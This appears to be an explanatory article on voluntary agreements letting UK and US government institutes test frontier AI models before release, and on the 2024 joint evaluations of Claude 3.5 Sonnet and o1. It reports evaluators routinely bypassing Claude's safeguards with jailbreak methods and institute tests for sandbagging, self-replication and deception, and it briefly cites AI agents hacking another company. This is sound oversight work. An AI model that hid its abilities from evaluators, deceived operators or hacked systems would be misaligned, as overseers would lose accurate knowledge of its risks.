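# What became of the agreements for government testing of AI models before release

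## The two institutes and the promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to let government researchers in Britain and the United States test their newest models before release. Each country founded an institute to do the testing. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to stop a release. Both institutes still exist in December 2026, under new names and with somewhat different tasks.

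### Models, safeguards and tests

The agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Models that qualified in 2023 no longer do. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading medical scans. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British institute, acknowledged that the term "frontier" was contested and kept narrow systems within the institute's reach where the potential for harm was high.

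A model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to make a weapon. As safeguards, companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor users. These safeguards were weak in 2023. The UK government wrote in the same paper that they could not prevent determined people from misusing the systems then available. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. The company writes the card itself, and outsiders have few ways of checking it.

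In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company tests a model before its release. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, described three techniques that the British institute planned to use. In red teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model would help a person with bad intentions do real harm. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as access to an outside database, and measure how well it acts with little supervision.

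All of these tests also work on a model that is already on sale, and some questions are easier to answer then. The British founding paper proposed studying effects on society partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. But if a test before release finds a problem, the company can still retrain the model, strengthen a filter or delay the launch before anyone outside has had the chance to misuse it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

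The agreements matter because only the company has a model before its release, and a government without legal powers has to ask for it. Once a model is open to the public, anyone can test it. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with weights that anyone could download, and the American institute assessed it afterwards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compared the agreements with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. AI companies, by contrast, had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models.

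### Early access and the White House commitments

Britain received the first promise on 12 June 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was meant to help the government build better tests and understand the systems' opportunities and risks. Sunak allocated £100 million to an expert taskforce that would do this work.

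"Early" access suggests a model the public does not have yet, while "priority" access could mean only a good place in the queue for a product already on sale. Sunak named no models and no dates. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what sort of data the companies had pledged to share. The government was hardly ready to receive any data. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, later recalled in a progress report of the AI Safety Institute (2024) that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

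The American promises came on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, partly by independent experts. The testing would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and broader effects on society. The companies also promised to report publicly what their systems could do, where they fell short and which uses were inappropriate. System cards now contain roughly this information.

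The companies did not commit to giving any government body a model to test. Each company could choose its own consultants as the independent experts. The companies did promise to share information with governments, but the examples given were good practices and attempts to get around safeguards, not access to unreleased systems. The commitments were non-binding, as the legal news service JD Supra noted at the time, and they applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best in July 2023. Biden's staff presented them as a first step. They were already drafting an executive order and said the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation.

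### What companies and governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A smaller session on the second day dealt with testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's conclusions, lists ten governments and the European Union as participants. China took part in the summit but is not on the list. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

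The participants said it was important to work together to test the next generation of models against risks to national security, safety and society, and that new models should be rigorously assessed both before and after deployment. Developers were responsible for designing and running safety tests and for fixing the problems they found. Governments saw an "increasing role" for themselves in making sure that external evaluations took place. They planned to invest in their own ability to test, share results with one another where they safely could, and work towards common standards.

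The statement set out what companies and governments ought to do but required very little of them. No company promised in it to hand over any model by a particular time. The governments' role covered models "developed within their countries" and depended on local law. This was awkward for Britain because, apart from London-based Google DeepMind, the developers that mattered most to its institute were American. A further clause preserved governments' right to protect their citizens wherever companies deployed a model, but gave them no way to get early access to one.

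Ministers described the result more boldly. In the UK government's press release closing the summit (2023), Sunak spoke of a historic agreement to test models before and after release, and argued that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before they went public; xAI was on the chair's list but not among the eight. The chair's statement contains no such undertaking, though one may well have existed in conversation or in letters. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the government's press release that voluntary commitments were good but not meaningful without more accountability.

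### The founding of the institutes

Sunak had announced the British institute on 26 October, a week before the session, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Parliament from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023). It opened on 2 November. Its first staff were the taskforce's research team, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The government promised to keep yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

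The founding paper argued that a state should do this work because companies tested their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that a public body would be free of commercial pressure, and that some questions, especially those about weapons, required secret knowledge that only governments had. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its first priorities included testing whether models could help people with cybercrime or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether models might deceive their operators or copy themselves.

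*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the British institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release. It defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment that helps people to understand a system. A model cannot pass or fail such an evaluation, and the results set no conditions for deployment. The paper warned that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model could do, and it acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems. The companies had pledged that access to the taskforce, on terms that nobody had published. When the institute opened, the government said it would "seek" the same access for it.

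The American institute was created in the same weeks. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said at Bletchley that the two bodies would work "in lockstep". The American institute's legal background was Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST had done that work for more than 120 years. Like NIST, the new institute was to develop tests and guidelines rather than license products.

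### From joint plans to signed agreements

The British AI Safety Institute started work first. In its third progress report, early in 2024, it announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing of advanced systems for potentially harmful capabilities. It had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding between the two governments, a written statement of intent that a court cannot normally enforce. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, exchange staff and information, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The governments could arrange that test themselves, but to test an unreleased model they needed the cooperation of the company that developed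 it, and no company had signed the memorandum.

A larger group of companies made the next promises at a second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included firms from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China (Zhipu, now called Z.ai). More joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define in it the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measures could bring its risks below the thresholds.

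On paper this went further than anything agreed at Bletchley, because it tied decisions about release to findings about risk. But the companies set the risk thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judged whether a model had crossed one. A company was also to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", which might come from independent evaluators or from the government of the country where it has its headquarters. It was to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in its risk assessments, "if at all". A company could therefore keep its commitments without showing an unreleased model to either institute.

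On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced its own agreements, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called them "just the start". Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

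These memoranda were the most definite promises of the two years, because they were signed documents that named the institute, the companies and access before release. They were not legally binding, as Fiona Jackson (2024) pointed out the next day in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They also covered only two of the seven companies that had gone to the White House thirteen months before. Google, whose DeepMind division had been among the first to promise Britain access, was not part of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the signing in the context of a growing push to regulate the catastrophic risks of AI by law, and mentioned a disputed proposal in California. Companies facing possible regulation had a reason to show that voluntary testing could work, though their motives may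 have been mixed.

### The names of the institutes

Both institutes have since changed their names. Articles from 2024 often use the abbreviation AISI for either of them, but it now refers to the British one.

**The British institute**

- April 2023: the government announces the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- February 2025: the institute becomes the AI Security Institute (AISI).

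**The American institute**

- November 2023: the government announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- June 2025: it becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, by the account of Carvao (2025).
- Autumn 2026: it becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Donald Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

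The AI Security Institute's tasks still include testing leading systems before their release, and its American counterpart still offers developers voluntary agreements. Both therefore depend, as they did in 2023, on companies being willing to hand over a model. A company in a hurry to launch might refuse, and a new government might not ask, so the promises of 2023 and 2024 may not be a lasting check on the companies.

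## What the agreements promise and what would make them a check

Whether these promises bind anyone depends first on their wording, little of which is public. Britain has published three memoranda with AI companies in full. The American agreements promise more, but the public knows them only from press releases and remarks by officials and the companies.

### The American memoranda of August 2024

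Under the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, the American institute was to receive "major new models" before release, but the announcement did not define "major". A company could reasonably count a new flagship as major but not a smaller, cheaper version or an update that gives an existing model new tools, although either might change what a user can do. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described the scope more loosely as "pre-release testing of our future models".

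NIST also did not say in its announcement how long before release the institute would receive a model, whether the model's safeguards would be switched on, whether the institute could publish what it found, or how either side could end the arrangement. The memoranda themselves may settle some of this. NIST described the purpose as joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. That sounds more like a research partnership than an inspection scheme, and a research partner can usually turn down a project without breaking any promise.

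### Britain's three published memoranda

The earliest of the British texts is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns public services, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Under one clause, the two sides will continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute. The memorandum contains no promise to hand over a model before release.

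OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025 and is looser still. It covers the use of AI in government, data centres and an exchange of technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) introduces the work with the institute with "This may include". The possibilities it lists are an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute, with a new programme for sharing technical information and possible joint research on safety. Because the wording is "may", OpenAI could do none of these things and still comply with the text.

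Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company gives the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and shares information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. Like Sunak in June 2023, the memorandum doesn't make clear what "priority" means.

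Google DeepMind's own account of what happens in practice is more reassuring. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. They presented the memorandum as a step from testing into wider research, with shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. If so, the two sides were already regularly testing models before release when they signed the memorandum, and did not think it necessary to include that practice in it.

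The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI may not show all the early access Britain gets from those companies, because both refer to partnerships that already existed and neither reproduces the terms. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told a House of Commons committee on 8 July 2026 that Britain had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had seen them "well before deployment" (transcript, Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). By his account, Britain gets considerably more than the published texts require.

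### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluation of models before public release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

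According to the same announcement, the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for the technology. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, citing a spokesperson, that this applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST did not list the changes, but its two press releases describe the purpose of the work differently. The 2024 release refers to safe and trustworthy AI and cites Biden's executive order, while the 2026 release refers to national security and lists among the benefits a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition".

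The 2026 announcement gives more detail than its predecessor about what evaluators receive. Developers "frequently" give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked against that wording, but not whether the model could give the answer. With the safeguards removed, the evaluator can measure what a user could learn from the model after finding a way around them. But "frequently" only describes common practice, so if a company stopped supplying such models, nobody could tell from the announcement whether it had broken a term.

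The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where government specialists can question a model using secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the institute's group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST said the drafters kept the agreements flexible so that the parties could respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility is useful, but it also makes it harder to say that anyone has departed from the terms.

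Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes and described them in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). Its work with the American institute is largely about method: shared datasets, frameworks and procedures for provoking a system into unexpected behaviour or misuse. With the British institute, it plans research on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft mentions tests of its frontier models but does not say when it will provide the models, and the phrase "pre-deployment evaluations" comes from NIST.

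In August 2026, the White House completed a testing framework under Executive Order 14409. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the framework was also voluntary and that the government had not made the document public.

### The terms side by side

| Agreement | What is public | Models covered | When the institute gets them | Duration |
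|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024, since renegotiated | Press releases | "Major new models" (2024 wording) | Before and after release | Not stated |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text | None specified | Not stated | No end date |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | None specified | Not stated | No end date |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text | Frontier models | "Priority" access | 36 months |
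| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Press release and Microsoft's post | Frontier models | Before and after release | Not stated |
| UK with Microsoft, May 2026 | Microsoft's post | Microsoft's frontier models | Not stated | Not stated |

The public terms don't set a minimum number of days for testing. The companies and governments probably left this out deliberately, since launch dates move and a company may not settle on the final version of a model until shortly before release. Still, an outsider would want to see a minimum period more than any other term, because almost everything an institute can do with a model takes time.

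British evaluators, like their American colleagues, have had access to more than the ordinary product. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute said Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the institute ran hacking tests with the companies' cyber classifiers disabled. These classifiers are separate programs that screen for requests to help with an attack. The three British memoranda contain nothing about classified testing or removing safeguards.

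Isaac and Larter expected joint reports with the British institute, and Microsoft undertook to share what it learned, but neither arrangement, as described, entitles an institute to publish a finding that the company would rather keep private. The British government is also reluctant to disclose which models it has tested. After Google DeepMind gave the institute its Gemini 3 model before release, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. On 14 January 2026, Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and said that the institute aimed to publish results where it could. His answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary questions. In March he gave nearly the same reply to a question about the institute's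 assessment of xAI's chatbot Grok (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

All three British texts are explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. The American memoranda of 2024 were not binding either, and in 2026 NIST wrote only of "voluntary product improvements" resulting from the work. The British texts do allow for separate binding agreements. A confidentiality contract, for example, might well be enforceable, but it would protect the company's secrets without giving the government a right to access the next model. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, participation must neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts. There are good reasons for such a clause in procurement law, but it prevents the government from using contracts to reward access or punish a refusal.

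The published memoranda have no termination clause. They are non-binding, so a party can leave without notice or explanation by no longer doing what they describe. Google DeepMind's memorandum will expire towards the end of 2028.

### Four conditions for a check

A check, in the sense used here, is an arrangement that can obtain access, establish facts and affect a release even when the company would rather it did not. It has to meet four conditions:

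1. The institute has a right to the model that does not depend on the company's goodwill.
2. It has the means to establish the facts about the model, and enough independence to report them.
3. Its findings have consequences for the release.
4. The arrangement survives a change of government and a change in the company's interests.

The companies never promised to meet this demanding standard. It is still the right one for judging whether the public can rely on the agreements, because outside testing matters most when a company is in a hurry or has something to hide.

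The British minister Narayan told the committee that Britain had kept its "very tenuous" ability to evaluate models through "capability, not statute". Companies bring their models to the institute because its researchers are good at finding problems. Another minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Oxford researchers warned in July 2026 that Britain depends for frontier AI on commercial relationships that others can alter or withdraw, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

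Narayan had a reasonable defence. He knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that got models before release because a statute required it. Britain was the only other country with early access to the closed models of all three leading companies, and he did not want to replace a method that worked with one that might not, though he did not rule out legislation. He may well be right about what works, but his argument does not address what happens if a company stops finding the institute useful or finds its findings embarrassing. A British statute would have limits too, because the companies train most of these models in the United States. Parliament could attach conditions to a release in Britain, but could not easily regulate work in a Californian laboratory.

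To establish facts about a model, an institute needs skilled staff, computing power and time as well as access. It also needs two versions of the model, one without safeguards and the one that customers will get. In July, Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, told Narayan that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee further detail. Both could be right, because an institute can run a full set of tests without testing the exact system that goes on sale.

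Neither a company nor a politician who wants it to succeed or suffer should be able to decide what the evaluators find. In November 2026 the Associated Press learned that a White House office had asked officials at the American institute to report to it informally, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the story under a headline about concerns over independence. An evaluator under instruction can still run a sound test, but outsiders have to take the result on trust, which testing by a public body was supposed to make unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith", and this applies to governments as much as to companies.

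Requirements short of a veto would also count as consequences if the company could not opt out of them. A company might have to wait until the evaluators have finished, answer their findings in writing before launch, or accept that the institute will publish them. In January 2026, Narayan was asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought likely to help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He mentioned the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, and existing laws on chemical and biological incidents. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) under the heading of weapons of mass destruction, includes no power to hold back a release. When Maynard suggested in July that Britain could not stop these models from being released, Narayan agreed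 and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

The institutes do influence releases. The British government said in April 2026 that its institute's findings had led to "tangible changes" in models before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after work by the two institutes. A repaired safeguard protects people just as well if the company repaired it voluntarily. But the institutes lose this influence when a company disagrees or when a repair would delay a launch. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). Her example is weaker evidence about testing than it looks, because the government had declined two months earlier to give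 any details of an assessment of Grok, and little can be concluded without knowing what took place.

The American agreements have survived one change of government. The Biden administration signed the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Trump administration kept them and added three companies. That counts in the agreements' favour, and many people would not have predicted it in early 2025. But the new administration also renegotiated them to suit its own directives, and nothing in the public terms would have prevented it from dropping them. It was lucky that the administration wanted to keep them, and the next one may want to as well.

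Britain has not passed the law that would have made the institute's survival less a matter of luck. In January 2025 the government repeated its manifesto commitment to binding requirements on the companies that develop the most powerful models, and said its proposals would put the institute on a permanent footing, according to UK Parliament (2025). Asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Testing was still voluntary in August 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter from that September in which Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked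 another company.

Britain's access is also vulnerable to pressure from another government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had reversed the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The United States is not a party to any of the British memoranda. A company willing to share its model might still have complied with the request, and would have broken no binding promise to Britain by doing so.

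An arrangement that works only while both sides want it to is a courtesy arrangement. Such arrangements can last for decades and do a great deal of good. An institute with excellent staff and voluntary access may learn more than a regulator with a legal right to access and nobody able to use it. A government might also meet some of the four conditions but not others. It might have a right of access to every model but no power over its release, or it might have power over releases but rely on evaluators who answer to the president's staff.

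### Late access, partial access, refusal and non-disclosure

A lapse is a release for which promised or customary early access did not take place, whoever caused it. The definition includes custom because the promises are so vague. If a company gave an institute three weeks with each of its last four models and gives it nothing with the fifth, something has gone wrong, even if no written term required the three weeks. The definition covers any cause because the public goes without an outside test whether the company withholds the model, a government tells it to, or the institute fails to ask or has too few staff to accept, although the remedy would depend on the cause.

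The simplest form is refusal, where the institute gets no access before release because the company will not give it or someone else has forbidden it. A company can also refuse without saying so, by leaving an email unanswered until after the launch.

Access is late when the institute gets the model before the public does, but with less time than the company promised or usually gives, so that the institute cannot finish its normal tests or the company cannot act on the results. Two days may be enough for a minor update to a model the institute already knows well, so a short window is not always late. Access that begins on or after launch day is testing after release, and for the purpose of these agreements it counts as refusal.

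Partial access means that the institute receives less than it needs or has usually had. The company might supply the model with all its refusals intact, leave out the tools that customers will be able to connect to it, or hand over an early version and continue training it. It might also allow tests of whether the model helps with hacking but not of whether it helps with biological weapons. Partial access is a lapse only for the part withheld, and it can be hard to spot because the company can truthfully report that a government tested its model.

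When neither the company nor the government discloses whether an institute had access to a model before release, or on what terms, the public cannot count lapses, because a model tested in secret looks the same from outside as one that nobody tested. Non-disclosure is not itself a lapse, since access may have been early and complete. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. An unannounced model is a commercial secret, and a detailed account of how evaluators got past a safeguard would help criminals. Those reasons are weaker once the model is on sale and the public would learn only whether the institute had it before release, and for how many days.

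### A model handed over five working days before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a new flagship model on a Monday. A week earlier, it gives both institutes two versions of the model, one with the ordinary safeguards and one without. The evaluators have five working days to test them.

As far as the press releases show, the company has kept the American agreements, because the model is a major one and the institute has it before the public does. If the company is Google DeepMind, it has probably also kept its memorandum with Britain, since a week's head start is a kind of priority. The published British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI contain no promise about early access.

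The week gives evaluators time to run automated question sets and hacking exercises, and experts time to start trying to break the safeguards. It is probably too short for a study of human uplift, which has to recruit participants. On Thursday the company adjusts one of its filters, so part of the week's work now describes a slightly different system from the one customers will use. On Friday afternoon a tester finds a way of wording questions that gets the model to help with a dangerous biological procedure. The public terms allow the company to repair the fault over the weekend, postpone the launch, or go ahead on Monday and repair it later.

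The company's conduct looks much less satisfactory when measured against the four conditions. The institutes had no right to the model and got it because the company chose to send it. The version without safeguards helped them establish some facts, but not all the ones they would have wanted, and whether they could report them freely depends on arrangements outside the example. Any consequences of the finding were the company's choice. A single release cannot show whether the arrangement would last under a new government or stronger competition, but no public term would prevent the company from sending its next model two days before launch.

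Whether the week amounts to a lapse depends on the company's past practice. If it usually allows three weeks, the institutes have had late access, even though the company has broken no written promise. If it normally allows five days, the custom is weak but there is no lapse. The access would also have been partial if the company had withheld the version without safeguards after supplying one for earlier models. If the company reports in its system card only that government institutes tested the model, readers will not learn that the test lasted a week or that the filter changed on the Thursday.

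More testing time would improve the tests, but it would not make the agreements a check on the company. A tester with three weeks might find a fault on the second day, and the company would still decide alone what to do about it. Five days could be enough for a check if the institute had a right to access the model and could demand another week at the end, and if the company had to wait before releasing it.

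## What the tests examined, found and changed

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published technical reports on two models they had tested together before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now obsolete, and their scores are only of historical interest. But the evaluators were unusually open about their methods, and in 2026 the British institute uses much harder versions of some of the same kinds of task.

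### How an institute tests an unreleased model

Testing begins when the company gives the evaluators access to the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then abbreviated their names, reported having access to Claude for a limited period but did not give the number of days. The model may also be unfinished, as with o1, which OpenAI supplied in a version that did not have all the protections planned for the public one.

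The evaluators then choose which risks to examine. For Claude they tested biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards, and for o1 they tested all of these except the safeguards. They include software development because a model that writes good software can help make other AI systems more capable. The British institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it has since added tests for early signs of self-replication and for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities from evaluators.

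The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. The American institute used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, such as finding the fault in a protocol or reading a table in a research paper. It preferred practical questions because models already came close to experts on textbook knowledge, so it would learn little about the risk from a slightly better score there.

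Hacking and programming tasks require a model to take actions, so evaluators turn the model into an agent. Their software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has tried so far. The model replies with a proposed command. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends the whole record back. This continues until the model solves the task or uses up its allowance, which was 100 messages in the American hacking test of o1. In a typical hacking task, the model must find a "flag", a random string hidden in the target system, which a computer can check to score the attempt.

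Small faults in this set-up can make a capable model look weak. Evaluators therefore run practice tasks, read the results, and fix the prompts and tools before they run the full set of tests. They had to run the full set twice with o1 because the model had trouble using tools and formatting its output.

The hacking tests allow repeated attempts, since a hacker who can see whether a break-in has worked can try again. The main score is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. By this measure, o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, compared with an average success rate of about 35% on a single attempt.

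Test scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are for people. In biology, the American institute compared the models with PhD-level scientists who had answered the same questions. In hacking, British experts rated each task by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in the field, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The levels above these are experts and then nation-state hackers, but none of the tasks required the skill of a nation-state hacker.

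Specialists also look at how a model attempts its tasks. When Claude failed some hacking tasks on its own, British evaluators gave it hints or corrected a step to find out how much human help it needed. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Officials from two other agencies helped with the biology testing, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

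Finally, the evaluators write up their findings and give them to the company. Both companies received initial findings before launch. The findings became public four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's.

### The joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

According to Jackson, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in August 2024 that the British institute had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. But the two evaluations that autumn came with a full account of their methods and results.

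To estimate what each release would add, the institutes compared the new model with models already available. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
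| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the fourth row, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the model matched the best improvement by humans. The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in one summary line, but its results section and NIST's overview both give 36%.

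Several of the gaps are tiny. The Claude test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so the difference between 36% and 29% is one task, as is the difference between 32.5% and 35% on the American challenges. A month later, when the upgraded Claude served as a comparison model for o1, it scored 46% on apprentice-level tasks, up from 36%. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and the institutes advised against using the figures to rank models.

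The overall findings are more reliable. o1 performed about as well as the models already available, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them could. No model solved any American challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

In biology, Claude scored below the human experts on three of the five question sets and about level with them on reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored below the experts without software for analysing sequences, but slightly above them when the evaluators provided it. The British institute also tested biology but chose not to publish its results for either model.

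The results for Claude's safeguards were worse. American evaluators tried publicly known ways of getting around them, and most worked. British evaluators, who also had private methods, could routinely get past the safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model on 22 October. It may have strengthened the safeguards in between or relied on other protections, and the release may have been reasonable because the model was modest for its time. The decision was Anthropic's, and the institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

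The testers also acknowledged that they had spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get more out of the models. They expected the public to discover techniques they had not had time to find. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the British evaluators could not determine o1's full hacking ability, given the time they had and the faults in the version they received.

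### Repairs before and after release

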